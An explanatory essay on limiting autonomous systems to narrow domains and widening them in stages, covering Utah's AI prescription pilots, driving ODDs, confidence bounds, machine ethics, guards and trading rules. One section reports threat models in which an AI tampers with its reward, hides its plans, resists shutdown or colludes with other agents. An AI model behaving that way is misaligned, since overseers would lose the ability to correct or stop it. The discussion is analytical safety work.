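# Confining autonomous systems to limited domains, and the evidence for staged deployment

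## What it means to confine a system and widen its use in stages

Confining an autonomous system means limiting the tasks it may do, the people who may use it, and the places and conditions in which it may operate. These limits define its domain. Developers and regulators confine systems because people can check a small domain more thoroughly than a large one, and they usually plan to widen the domain in stages as evidence comes in. Versions of this strategy exist in securities trading, medicine, driving and household robotics. Developers now also apply it to general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do far more kinds of task than their owners allow.

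A program that renews prescriptions has most of the features of a confined system whose use is widened in stages. In October 2025 Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an online AI health assistant. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the software to renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The software may not start a new medicine or change a treatment plan. The medicine must be on a fixed list, which excludes controlled substances (drugs that the law restricts because people abuse them).

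A patient first proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the label or the pill bottle. The software matches the name and the medicine, then checks Surescripts, an American prescription data network, for a newer prescription. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to the pharmacy; otherwise, the case goes to a physician. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah also reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.

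Escalation is handing a case to a person because it falls outside what the system may decide. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step, so the program has little autonomy for those 250 patients and more afterwards. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, regardless of how well it does each one. Doctronic's assistant is fairly general, at least within medicine. By the company's count, it has handled more than 14 million chats about whatever conditions people brought to it. Utah's agreement limits what the software is permitted to do in the program, but leaves its capabilities and the wider chat service unchanged.

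### Four ways to confine a system

"Narrow" can mean at least four different things, and it is easy to run them together.

A capability limit restricts what a system is able to do. A chess engine, for example, cannot order drugs, however the request is worded. This is the most dependable kind of limit because the system lacks the ability altogether, but a developer who starts from a general-purpose model has mostly given it up. The usual substitute is scoping, which means making the model answer only requests within a chosen domain and refuse the rest. A scoped model still has its other abilities and may still use them if the scoping fails.

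A limit on access restricts what a system can use, such as tools, accounts or motors. A program with no connection to a pharmacy can recommend any drug but can't dispense it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, outside testers who deliberately tried to make the software misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, but hard stops prevent it from dispensing controlled substances without authority. If those stops are in the ordering software rather than the model, a patient who persuades the model to prescribe opioids still won't get them.

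A limit on domain restricts where the system runs, whom it serves and what material it handles. Here, it serves only Utah residents with a verified identity and handles only medicines on the list. A limit on autonomy restricts what the system may do without approval, for example by requiring a physician to sign first.

These limits vary independently, so a system can be narrow in one respect and wide in another. A trading program may place only one type of order, but do so thousands of times a day with the firm's capital and nobody approving each trade. A driverless taxi may keep to the mapped streets of one city and yet carry passengers with no one at the wheel. In Utah, Nolla Health's acne app may write first prescriptions, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes, but Doctronic's pilot program may not. Nolla's app covers only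 eight medicines, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a figure of 191 for Doctronic. Which system is narrower therefore depends on whether one compares the prescriptions they may write or the medicines they cover.

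A system confined to a narrow domain can still cause harm. Doctronic's list as signed includes apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which corrects heart rhythm. Mistakenly renewing either could badly injure someone.

### The operational design domain and its edge

Engineers who build self-driving cars have the most developed vocabulary for describing domain limits. J3016, a standard published by the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. It uses the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions under which a driving system is designed to work, including the types of road, the weather, the time of day, the geographic area, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic. In practice the ODD is a written list, and anyone can check the car's behaviour against it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical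 AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency now uses a similar definition for any AI-based system.

A list of limits does little unless something happens when the system reaches one. There are three basic responses.

- Hand over. At level 3 of the SAE scheme the car asks a person to take the wheel, and that person has to be ready to do so.
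- Stop. At level 4 the car cannot count on anyone responding, so it must bring itself to what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, usually a halt in a reasonably safe place.
- Refuse. Software that has not yet begun a task can decline it. If Doctronic's program cannot match the patient to the name on the bottle, it tells the user that it cannot help and gives an address for technical support.

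A prescription program can refuse a request with little harm, though a patient it turns away may run out of tablets. Refusal is useless for a car already travelling at 60 miles an hour when it meets sudden fog. A better design often combines refusal with other responses. Legion, another company with a Utah agreement, renews only psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce lists the signs that require Legion's software to transfer a patient to a human clinician immediately: suicidality, severe adverse effects, indications of mania, pregnancy, or a request for a human.

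All of these responses depend on the system detecting that it has reached the edge of its ODD, which it may be unable to do even when the ODD is clearly defined. Rain is fairly easy to detect with a sensor. Mania is much harder to detect in a typed conversation, and a patient who wants the medicine has a reason to hide it.

Writing the list is also hard. Experts traditionally do it early in development, using their knowledge of the system and its surroundings. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, divide the job into a taxonomy (the parameters and their allowed ranges, such as speed or altitude) and an ontology (how the parameters constrain one another, such as how a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn). The ranges are often obvious, but Christensen and colleagues consider the interactions, especially those involving weather, almost impossible to specify in advance.

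So they derive the domain from recorded data instead. Every recorded condition that counts as inside the domain becomes an anchor point, and around each anchor sits a bell-shaped function whose value is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, each anchor i gives a local score αᵢ(x), and the method combines them:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

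Two anchors that score 0.5 and 0.4 give a combined score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition lies inside the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold, which the developers calibrate on held-back data according to how often they will tolerate wrongly excluding a valid condition. If any recorded condition known to lie outside the domain scores too high, the method shrinks the bell that contributes most to its score, and repeats this until every such condition scores below a lower limit. Drawing the tightest convex shape around all the good points would be simpler, but that shape can include regions where the system does not belong.

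Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic benchmarks and one real aviation case. The method always produces the same domain from the same data, which a certifying authority will want. But somebody still has to choose the parameters and decide which recorded conditions count as inside the domain, and the result cannot include a parameter that nobody measured. The method also assumes continuous quantities, such as altitude, rather than discrete ones, such as a list of medicines.

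### Stages and gates

Staged deployment means putting a system into use in steps, each with more autonomy, users or conditions than the last. A stage gate is a criterion, set in advance, that the system must meet before the next step begins. Setting it in advance matters most, because a developer who sees the results before deciding what is good enough is relying on their own judgment instead of a stage gate.

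The developer can extend the system to new users (children as well as stable adults, say), new tasks (first prescriptions as well as renewals) or new places (a second state), or can give it more autonomy. The three Utah pilots mainly increase autonomy from stage to stage. Physicians first approve each prescription before it goes out, then review every one afterwards, then check a sample, while the task and the state stay the same.

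| Pilot | Permitted task | Approval before issue | Review of every case after issue | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew 191 common medicines | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | Measures named, no figures |
| Legion | Renew psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Over 98% agreement with physicians, then over 99% |
| Nolla | Prescribe and renew eight acne medicines | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

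Only Legion and Nolla have gates in the strict sense. Doctronic's agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no level the software must reach. As written, the agreement lets the program advance based on the number of patients, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can demand further safeguards or end the agreement at any time.

Passing a gate is also weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. Legion's first gate allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, or 1.6%, but a system with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6% would still pass roughly one time in twenty. And disagreement with a physician is an imperfect measure of harm, because physicians disagree with each other, and a physician and a program can make the same mistake.

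The medicine list changes by a different process. The Office's director can approve an amendment to Doctronic's plan in writing after consulting the state's licensing division, and the agreement sets no test for approval. This could allow scope creep, in which a system's use or powers widen without the scrutiny given to its first approval. So far, HealthDay reports that Utah has narrowed the list, dropping two drugs after the state's medical licensing board protested.

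### The rule of three

Suppose a stage ends without a single failure. How much has the developer learned?

Call the true chance of failure in each case p. The chance that one case goes well is 1 − p, and if the cases are independent the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the largest p that a clean record has not made implausible. By convention that is the value at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

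(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n independent cases without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who might take a complication rate of zero at face value, and they recommend it for n above 30. They credit the formula to Hanley, a Canadian statistician who published it in 1983.

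For 1,000 clean cases, the bound is 0.3% (0.299% by the exact equation), or one failure in about 333. This is an upper limit and doesn't show how far below it the true failure rate lies. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of handling 1,000 cases without a failure. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 requires 30,000 clean cases.

Real stages are smaller. Nolla's first 100 patients could support a bound of 3% at best, and Doctronic's first 250 a bound of 1.2%. For Nolla's requirement to miss no hard stops, n counts only the patients who have one. If 10 of the first 100 do, n is too small for the shortcut, and the exact equation gives a bound of 26%. The bound also depends on how many cases are checked. Under the signed agreement, physicians review all of Doctronic's next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare describes this second phase as a 10% sample. Checking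 all 1,000 could support a bound of 0.3%, while checking 100 could support only 3%.

The rule rests on two assumptions, and O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* states both: the cases are independent, and the probability of failure stays constant.

Cases are not independent when they share a cause. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many users come back almost at once for a second or third prescription. Three renewals for one person with one medical history provide less evidence than three renewals for three people. Software makes this problem worse because every copy has the same defects. A fault that appears only when the kidneys fail would not show up in a thousand renewals for patients with healthy kidneys.

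The second assumption is that conditions stay the same, and widening the domain deliberately changes them. Pavelle said that the company kept all injectable drugs off the first list for safety, and that it hopes to add diabetes medicines and GLP-1s (the class that includes Ozempic) once the system has proved itself. Doses of GLP-1s usually increase over the first months, so renewing one requires a different judgement from renewing the same blood-pressure tablet for the sixth year. Suppose that, after 1,000 clean renewals of the old medicines, the new ones make up a fifth of requests and the software fails on 5% of those requests. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 0.8 × 0.3% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.24%, about four times the ceiling inferred from the clean record. Ruling this out would require an argument from pharmacology that the new cases resemble the old ones, because the number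 of clean renewals is not evidence that they do.

Conditions can also change while the written domain stays the same. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications run on models that another company maintains and may update without the application owner's control, so the tested configuration may no longer be the one in use. Giving a system more autonomy also changes the conditions. A physician who approves each prescription renewal beforehand can catch a wrong recommendation, but once approval comes afterwards, the same error reaches the pharmacy, and a record of harm from the supervised stage no longer applies.

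The cautious course is to restart the count for whatever is new, but this is slow. If the added medicines make up a fifth of requests, it takes about 5,000 renewals in total to collect the 1,000 clean cases that would lower the ceiling on their error rate to 0.3%.

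## Arguments for and against narrow domains

A clean record in one domain is weak evidence of how a system will perform in a wider one, so anyone who wants to keep a system narrow also needs reasons that do not depend on track records. One ethical reason is that people agree more readily on how a machine should behave when its job is narrow. Safety engineers add that they can list the hazards of a narrow job. Researchers who fear that people will lose control of AI point out that a system with few skills has few ways to take control. Each of these arguments could be right even if the others are wrong, and they support different kinds of limits.

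### Agreement about right conduct

The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson make the ethical argument in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. They work on machine ethics, the attempt to build moral decision-making into computers and robots.

1. Nobody has found a general set of ethical principles that everyone accepts.
2. People usually build machines for specific, limited domains.
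3. In many such domains, most ethicists would agree on what is permissible once they have a description of the situation.
4. Where ethicists disagree, the machine should not decide on its own.
5. So designers can specify right conduct for a limited domain without first settling ethics in general.

The Andersons tried this with a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. It has three duties: secure the benefit of the medicine, prevent the harm of missing it, and respect the patient's right to decide. Philosophers call these prima facie duties, meaning each should be followed unless another overrides it. For example, a person should keep promises but may break a trivial one to prevent serious harm.

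The hard part is deciding which duty takes priority when duties conflict. The Andersons gave a learning program cases in which people had already judged what was right, and it used inductive logic (reasoning from particular cases to a general rule) to find a principle that fitted them. Under that principle, a health care robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would allow any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The learning happens while the designers are writing the software. The principle then stays fixed, and people can read it.

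For each dose, the overseer, usually a physician, enters the time it is due, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, how long that harm takes to develop, the greatest benefit, and how long until the patient loses that benefit. In an invented example, an antibiotic is due at 10 a.m., and the physician scores the greatest harm as 2 on a scale from 0 to 2 and expects it to take 12 hours to develop. If the score rises evenly, it is 2 × t/12 after t hours. In this example, the robot reminds the patient at a score of 1 and notifies the overseer at 2.

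The patient refuses at 10 a.m., when the score is 0, and the robot accepts her decision. At 4 p.m. the score reaches 1 and the robot reminds her. If she still refuses, the score reaches 2 at 10 p.m. and the robot e-mails the physician. For a vitamin tablet with no harm and a small benefit, neither condition in the principle would hold, so the robot would accept her refusal without reminding her or e-mailing the physician.

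The Andersons programmed their principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could walk to a patient, bring medicine, talk and send e-mail. The robot needs no medical knowledge because the physician has already entered the difficult judgements, including how bad each harm would be.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Ethicists have argued for decades about whether to stop tube-feeding a patient who will never regain consciousness, though that is about as narrow a question as medicine offers. Calculators are useful in every field, and nobody disputes how they should behave. Agreement depends on how controversial a domain is, so narrowness helps mainly by letting designers pick one with few disputes. Premise 4 protects the argument from the remaining disputes, but it can considerably reduce what the machine does.

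The Andersons also assume that the patient is an adult and competent to decide. Without that assumption, an apparently narrow job requires broad understanding. A patient might refuse a tablet because it upset her stomach last time, because she has dementia and thinks the staff are poisoning her, or because her chest hurts and she wants a nurse. Each reason calls for a different response. Designers can keep the job narrow by having the robot refer such cases to a person, but the robot then has to recognise them.

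Extending the principle to a wider job is hard too. The Andersons imagined a more capable robot, EthEl, that would make rounds in an assisted-living home, fetching drinks, carrying messages, finding a nurse for a distressed resident and returning to its charger when its batteries ran low. They expected EthEl to need a more complicated principle but the same general approach. But if each duty can take five levels, three duties give 125 possible descriptions of an action, which a panel of ethicists could go through in an afternoon or two. Six duties give 15,625, too many to go through in that time.

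### Situations the designers foresaw

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argue in *Why Machine Ethics?* that machines should have moral capacities of their own because it is hard to foresee the situations they will face. They say that autonomous systems are coming regardless, and that hundreds of engineers work on separate components of each one, so no single person may understand how the whole system will respond to new inputs. If engineers cannot predict what a system will do, the system has to assess whether its options are acceptable. They expect this ability to let people use machines in settings that would otherwise be too risky.

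A machine with "bounded morality" behaves inoffensively as long as every situation fits the constraints its designers predicted. Wendell Wallach also uses the term "operational morality", which Yale Scientific illustrates with a robot that cares for elderly people. Its designers can foresee that a patient might refuse medicine, so they program the response directly. Moral responsibility stays with the people who design and use the robot. When designers can no longer foresee the outcomes, the machine needs "functional morality", the ability to make moral judgements without direct instructions from people.

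Wallach rates technologies by their autonomy and their sensitivity to ethically relevant facts. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat has a little of each because it senses temperature and can turn on a furnace. In these terms, the argument for a narrow domain is that it keeps both low enough for operational morality to suffice.

Wallach also identifies the main difficulty, which he calls the "frames problem", of how a system knows that it is in a morally significant situation. A robot that fails to notice such a situation cannot hand over to a person, and the same problem arises at the edge of an ODD.

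A person can sometimes repair a narrow system's failure afterwards. Colin Allen once drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card until he neared the Pacific. The company's computer flagged his account because the purchase was almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no purchases in between. Allen telephoned, and a human agent listened to his story and removed the flag. The software had made a mistake in a narrow job, but a phone call was enough to correct it. Allen and colleagues ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation. That system's job could be just as narrow, but a person might not be able to correct the mistake in time.

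Another way to avoid hard moral choices is to change the surroundings. Peter Danielson makes this point in a review of Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Philosophers have long discussed whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Danielson observes that an elevator is in effect a driverless train, but the choice never arises because the enclosed shaft keeps people off the track. Factories and mines similarly keep most people away from their robots.

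Danielson also thinks that a morality for special-purpose robots may be more tractable than a general one. He cites Ronald Arkin's research on lethal military robots, which avoids disputes between ethical theories by relying on the agreed international rules of war. But a robot would still have to apply those rules. To follow the rule against attacking civilians, it would have to tell a farmer with a shovel from a fighter with a rifle, at a distance and perhaps in smoke.

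### Hazards that engineers can list

Safety engineers define a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. They list the hazards of a proposed system, change the design to remove or reduce each one, look for new hazards the changes introduced, and repeat. If fire is a hazard, they remove fuel and sources of ignition. If they cannot remove enough, they add a system to put fires out, and then they must consider how that system could fail.

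Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why this method favours specific functions. The hazards of a system depend on what it does and where it does it. Engineers can conjecture the hazards of a program that screens loan applications: poor decisions, racial bias, and manipulation by applicants. To do the same for a large language model with no fixed use, they would have to consider every function anyone might ask of it, in every setting, so the list of hazards would be open-ended.

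It might seem easier to skip the list and test the system thoroughly. The numbers make this impossible for the most dangerous uses. A catastrophic failure in an airliner may happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours, and a billion hours of testing is around 115,000 years. Nor does a clean test predict much by itself. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, then after n clean trials the chance that the next m are also clean is:

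(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is only slightly more than one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has about an even chance of running for another 1,000.

Engineers can predict a longer period of safe operation from the same amount of testing if they already have good reasons to think the design is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a team that is 95% confident, from its analysis of the design, that no dangerous faults remain. After n hours without failure, that team can expect about 10n more. Testing for 10,000 hours then supports 100,000 hours of use, which may cover a small fleet's first year, and the first year's record supports the second. This is a form of staged deployment in which each step can be larger than testing alone would justify. However, the larger steps depend on understanding the design, and Bloomfield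 and Rushby doubt that systems built on machine learning qualify, because their inner workings are opaque.

They therefore rely instead on a guard, a simpler component engineered by conventional methods that monitors the AI and can override it. The guard needs to perceive its surroundings independently of the AI. If a car's vision system can't detect white trucks against clouds and the guard relies on the same system, neither will brake. A guard with simple sensors avoids this error but makes cruder ones, such as braking hard for a cardboard box.

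Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the operational design domain into very small pieces, or micro-ODDs, and building a guard for each. In traffic, a forward-looking radar could trigger the emergency brake. On a highway, longer-range cameras could control the speed without AI to interpret the image. A detector would recognise the current micro-ODD and select the right guard. The car could then travel widely while each guard stayed simple. The detector is the weak point, because choosing the wrong guard could defeat the whole arrangement. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task is simple enough that it might not need AI, though this is a conjecture about a design.

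Listing the hazards in a small domain also takes imagination. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter bot that learned from its conversations, and within a day users had trained it to post racist abuse. Bloomfield and Rushby say that Microsoft should have anticipated this. Tay also shows that a domain described as small may not be, since casual conversation with anyone about anything has few limits.

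Even with a complete list of hazards, engineers still have to show that the system avoids each one, and a narrow domain helps less with that. For example, to prevent racial bias in loan decisions, developers can remove race from the training data, but the model may infer it from zip codes. Assigning race at random during training works better, but a company that builds on someone else's pre-trained model cannot do this. It can instead run each application several times with a different race entered and compare the decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that such methods give weak reasons for confidence, but the methods may be enough for a use that poses no immediate threat to life.

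### Whether general-purpose AI can be safe

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) of Delft University of Technology goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He works in system safety, a discipline that treats safety as a property of the software together with its operators, their instructions, their organisation and their surroundings. On this view, safety requirements can come only from a particular use, so the maker of a general-purpose model, which is supplied for no particular use, cannot claim that it is safe.

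Dobbe distinguishes safety from reliability. An accurate face-recognition system can do grave harm if malicious people use it. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, yet flying stays safe because pilots receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

The same reasoning applies to a narrow model, however. A weather model cannot be judged safe in isolation either. People should therefore define a model's use before they judge its safety, but this is not yet a reason to prefer a model with few abilities.

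Dobbe also argues that physical materials limit what an engineer can build, but software has no such limits, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the program should or should not do. System-safety researchers call this the curse of flexibility, and Dobbe considers large generative models its extreme case. Restricting such a model to one task does not make the model easier to understand. His practical advice, which is milder than his slogan, is to build simpler models for many safety-critical uses.

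A possible compromise, based on Bloomfield and Rushby's guards, is to put a complicated model behind a simple check. Whether that is good enough depends on the error, because a hard stop can block a controlled substance, but no comparably simple check can determine whether a reply to a suicidal patient is right.

### Skills and the loss of control

Some researchers worry that an AI system could pursue aims its designers did not intend and gain enough power that people could no longer stop it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) considers whether specialization would reduce this danger. The argument that it would has four steps.

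1. Automating many kinds of task does not require one system that can do them all.
2. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, would find it hard to gain power and keep it.
3. People can also predict and correct a less capable system more easily.
4. So a set of specialised systems could do much of the useful work, such as research on cancer, at less risk.

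Carlsmith does not treat all harmful failures alike. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends power only to town A. People in town B may suffer badly, but the failure is limited because the system is not trying to seize more computers or stop its operators from correcting it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes one way the limit could disappear. Developers often train an agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward stored in computer memory. An agent that understood this could get the highest possible reward by overwriting the number, and it would then have reason to stop people from switching it off. The paper compares the agent to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish but can simply take the fish once it is grown.

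To tamper with its reward, an agent must understand computing and machine learning, reach the right part of the memory, hide its plan and carry it out against opposition. A chess engine can do none of these things, however strongly its training rewards winning. The full account is contestable, because it assumes that a trained agent keeps pursuing reward in situations it has never met, and the experiments that Bengio and colleagues cite show only weak forms of tampering in scenarios that researchers engineered. The case for narrow skills does not depend on the full account being right, because a system without the necessary skills cannot act on bad aims, whatever their source.

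Carlsmith himself lists exceptions to step 2. A system that is very good at hacking into computers and copying itself could spread widely without any other skill. One skilled in biology could design a new virus, and one skilled at manipulating people could swing an election. Limiting a system to one of these specialties therefore removes little of the danger.

Several narrow systems might also do together what none could do alone. Bengio and colleagues accept that people may be able to run narrow agents safely if the agents' capabilities stay limited, but warn that such agents could collude. Carlsmith notes that well-coordinated specialists can end up acting as a general agent. These concerns apply to proposals like Eric Drexler's, which would supply advanced AI as many specialised services. Checking each system separately would miss these risks, and the number of pairs to check grows quickly,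 from 10 for five systems to 1,225 for fifty.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that developers should stop short of building systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, all three at or above the human level. By intelligence he means how well a system does its tasks. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

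AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has high intelligence in that one field but little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little intelligence or generality. A future car that drove better than any person would have autonomy and intelligence, but it could only drive. Judged by these three traits, none of these systems poses much risk of escaping human control.

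The scheme also shows that developers can choose which property to reduce. They can lower autonomy by requiring approval or by running the system in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what it can affect. They can lower generality by training a model to suppress dangerous knowledge, though researchers have struggled to make the suppression last. And they can use a weaker model when the task is easy, as summarizing a document often is.

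A system that poses little risk of escaping human control can still pose a high risk of ordinary harm, as a self-driving car does if it drives badly. Carlsmith's self-copying hacker, like the car, has autonomy and intelligence but little generality, yet it might be very hard to stop. The scheme works better if people ask which skills a system has as well as how many.

### Tools, agents and competition

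An older proposal focuses on autonomy. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to a person, who decides whether to take it. Such a tool could be very general, because its safety depends on people understanding and choosing the actions that follow from its answers.

The physicist Max Tegmark revived the idea of tool AI in 2024 and broadened it to include any system that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. He argues that such systems could deliver most of what people want from AI. His definition allows a good deal of autonomy in a narrow domain, such as driving. Aguirre likewise wants society to build powerful, trustworthy tools instead of autonomous general systems.

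Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gave the best-known reply to the earlier version. He argued that agents will beat tools economically because much of what people want done requires action. A navigation system that also drives the car, for example, saves a driver's wages. He also argued that agents will become better at answering questions, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to compute will learn faster than one that must wait for people to choose, so somebody who wanted only answers might still prefer an agent.

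Carlsmith makes a similar case about generality. A factory with specialised robots may have to buy new ones whenever its product changes. One assistant is easier to manage than separate assistants for e-mail, scheduling and travel. General training may even be the only practical way to automate some jobs, including some that seem narrow. For example, there are too few good railway systems for a model to learn to design one directly from examples, so a developer may have to start with a model that has learned about many other things. He also expects strong incentives to keep making the most advanced systems more capable, in which case safety methods that depend on limited capability would not apply to them.

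Specialization also has commercial advantages. As Carlsmith notes, the flashlight and camera in an iPhone are worse than the best separate ones because a maker can optimise a product more heavily for a single function, but most people carry the phone instead.

The competition objection concerns whether people will keep systems narrow, not whether narrow systems are safer. It is stronger in some markets than in others. A rival cannot take over prescription renewals in Utah just by offering a more general product, because the state decides what software may do there. Developers of general-purpose models seldom need comparable permission to add capabilities. Aguirre's proposal to "close the gates" would in effect create such a requirement, which would have to bind competing companies and countries at the same time.

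Keeping systems narrow might still be worthwhile even if it works only for a time. Carlsmith suggests that people could use fairly advanced specialised systems to find safety methods that work for more capable ones. He also warns that the specialised systems may fail to produce an adequate plan, which would tempt people to build stronger ones and try again.

### The bounded AI conjecture

Supporters of "bounded AI" answer the competition objection by conjecturing that there is a middle range of capability in which a system is useful enough that people will want it but too limited to cause a catastrophe. If each skill is treated as a separate dimension, this range would lie between two thresholds. Combinations of skills above the lower threshold would deliver much of the benefit people hope for from superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Combinations above the higher one would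 let a system act without limit and without anyone being able to interrupt it.

A system in that range would be very strong at some things and weak at others. Drug research, for example, need not involve knowledge of politics or a talent for persuasion. Since nobody can measure the upper threshold exactly, supporters also want operators to be able to interrupt the system. That protects people only if operators can see trouble and act before it becomes unacceptable.

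AlphaFold is the best evidence for the conjecture. It has removed a bottleneck in biology, and nobody considers it a takeover risk. But one example from protein science does not establish that the range exists in other fields. The conjecture's supporters themselves say that beneficial skills are hard to separate from dangerous ones in high-risk domains such as psychotherapy, medical research and software for life-critical systems. A program that can persuade a frightened patient to leave a violent partner can probably persuade a patient to do harmful things too. Knowledge of how a virus evades the immune system helps both vaccine designers and attackers.

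A system can also leave the middle range after release if it learns from use or its owner connects it to new tools. Operators would have to check it against the upper threshold again after each change.

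## How dangers and rules differ in finance, medical software and home robots

An operator who rechecks a system after each change needs to look for different problems in different domains. Laws and technical standards are useful evidence of these problems because regulators often write them after something has gone wrong. However, rules lag behind technology, and some dangers are easier to write rules about than others. The same five questions apply to any domain: what goes wrong, how fast, whether anyone can undo it, who is exposed, and what the rules require before and after launch.

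### Trading programs

A faulty trading program can repeat its mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its Market Access Rule, shows how quickly the orders add up. Automated traders could by then place more than 1,000 orders a second. If a program malfunctions at that speed and keeps sending a $6,000 order (300 shares at $20), it will send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in the two minutes staff might take to detect the problem. The orders would exceed the capital of a broker with $50 million in under nine seconds.

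The damage can also spread to firms that made no mistake. On May 6, 2010, US markets fell more than 5% within minutes and recovered shortly afterwards. The SEC cited the episode to show how quickly a price shock could move across shares and futures. An exchange can reverse some of the damage by cancelling a trade that was plainly an error, but the investor on the other side may already have bought or sold something else because of it.

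Before Rule 15c3-5, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, with no check on the way. Traders called this naked access. The broker was legally responsible for every order but might not know it existed, and some brokers took the customer's word that it had controls. The rule, which brokers have had to follow since July 2011, ended the practice by requiring checks before an order reaches the market.

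The checks must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like errors, for instance because the price is unreasonably far from the current quote. The broker must control the checks itself, with a narrow exception for customers who are registered brokers and better placed to run them. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

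These checks are the kind of guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for AI, and they work as fast as the program does. But the rule lets the broker choose an "appropriate" limit, and a $1 billion limit would have let the whole $720 million through. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012, a year after brokers had to start complying.

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading cover more of a program's life cycle. Britain kept them after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes the current British text. Under the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm takes roughly these steps.

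1. It tests the program away from live trading, to show that it doesn't behave in unintended ways and still works when markets are under stress.
2. It checks that the program exchanges data correctly with the trading venue's systems.
3. A person whom senior management has designated authorises the launch.
4. The firm sets limits on how many financial instruments the program may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up, and how many venues it may use.
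5. During trading, the trader in charge and an independent risk controller both watch it in real time.
6. Each year the firm assesses its systems again and tests them at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

Step 4 is Article 8, headed "Controlled deployment of algorithms". According to a recital in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016 supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2016), firms should set cautious limits and monitor more intensively even if the program has already succeeded on another venue. The Commission therefore did not accept a clean record in one market as a substitute for evidence about the next, which is the right lesson from the rule of three. However, Article 8 contains no stage gate, so a firm might move from one share on one exchange to 500 shares on ten exchanges the following week without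 having to pass any test in the article. Article 15 requires firms to base their risk limits partly on how long they have used algorithmic trading, but a firm's years of experience are weak evidence about a program it wrote last month.

Article 15 also requires a throttle that automatically switches the system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it on again. The throttle is meant to stop a repeating fault even if nobody notices it in time.

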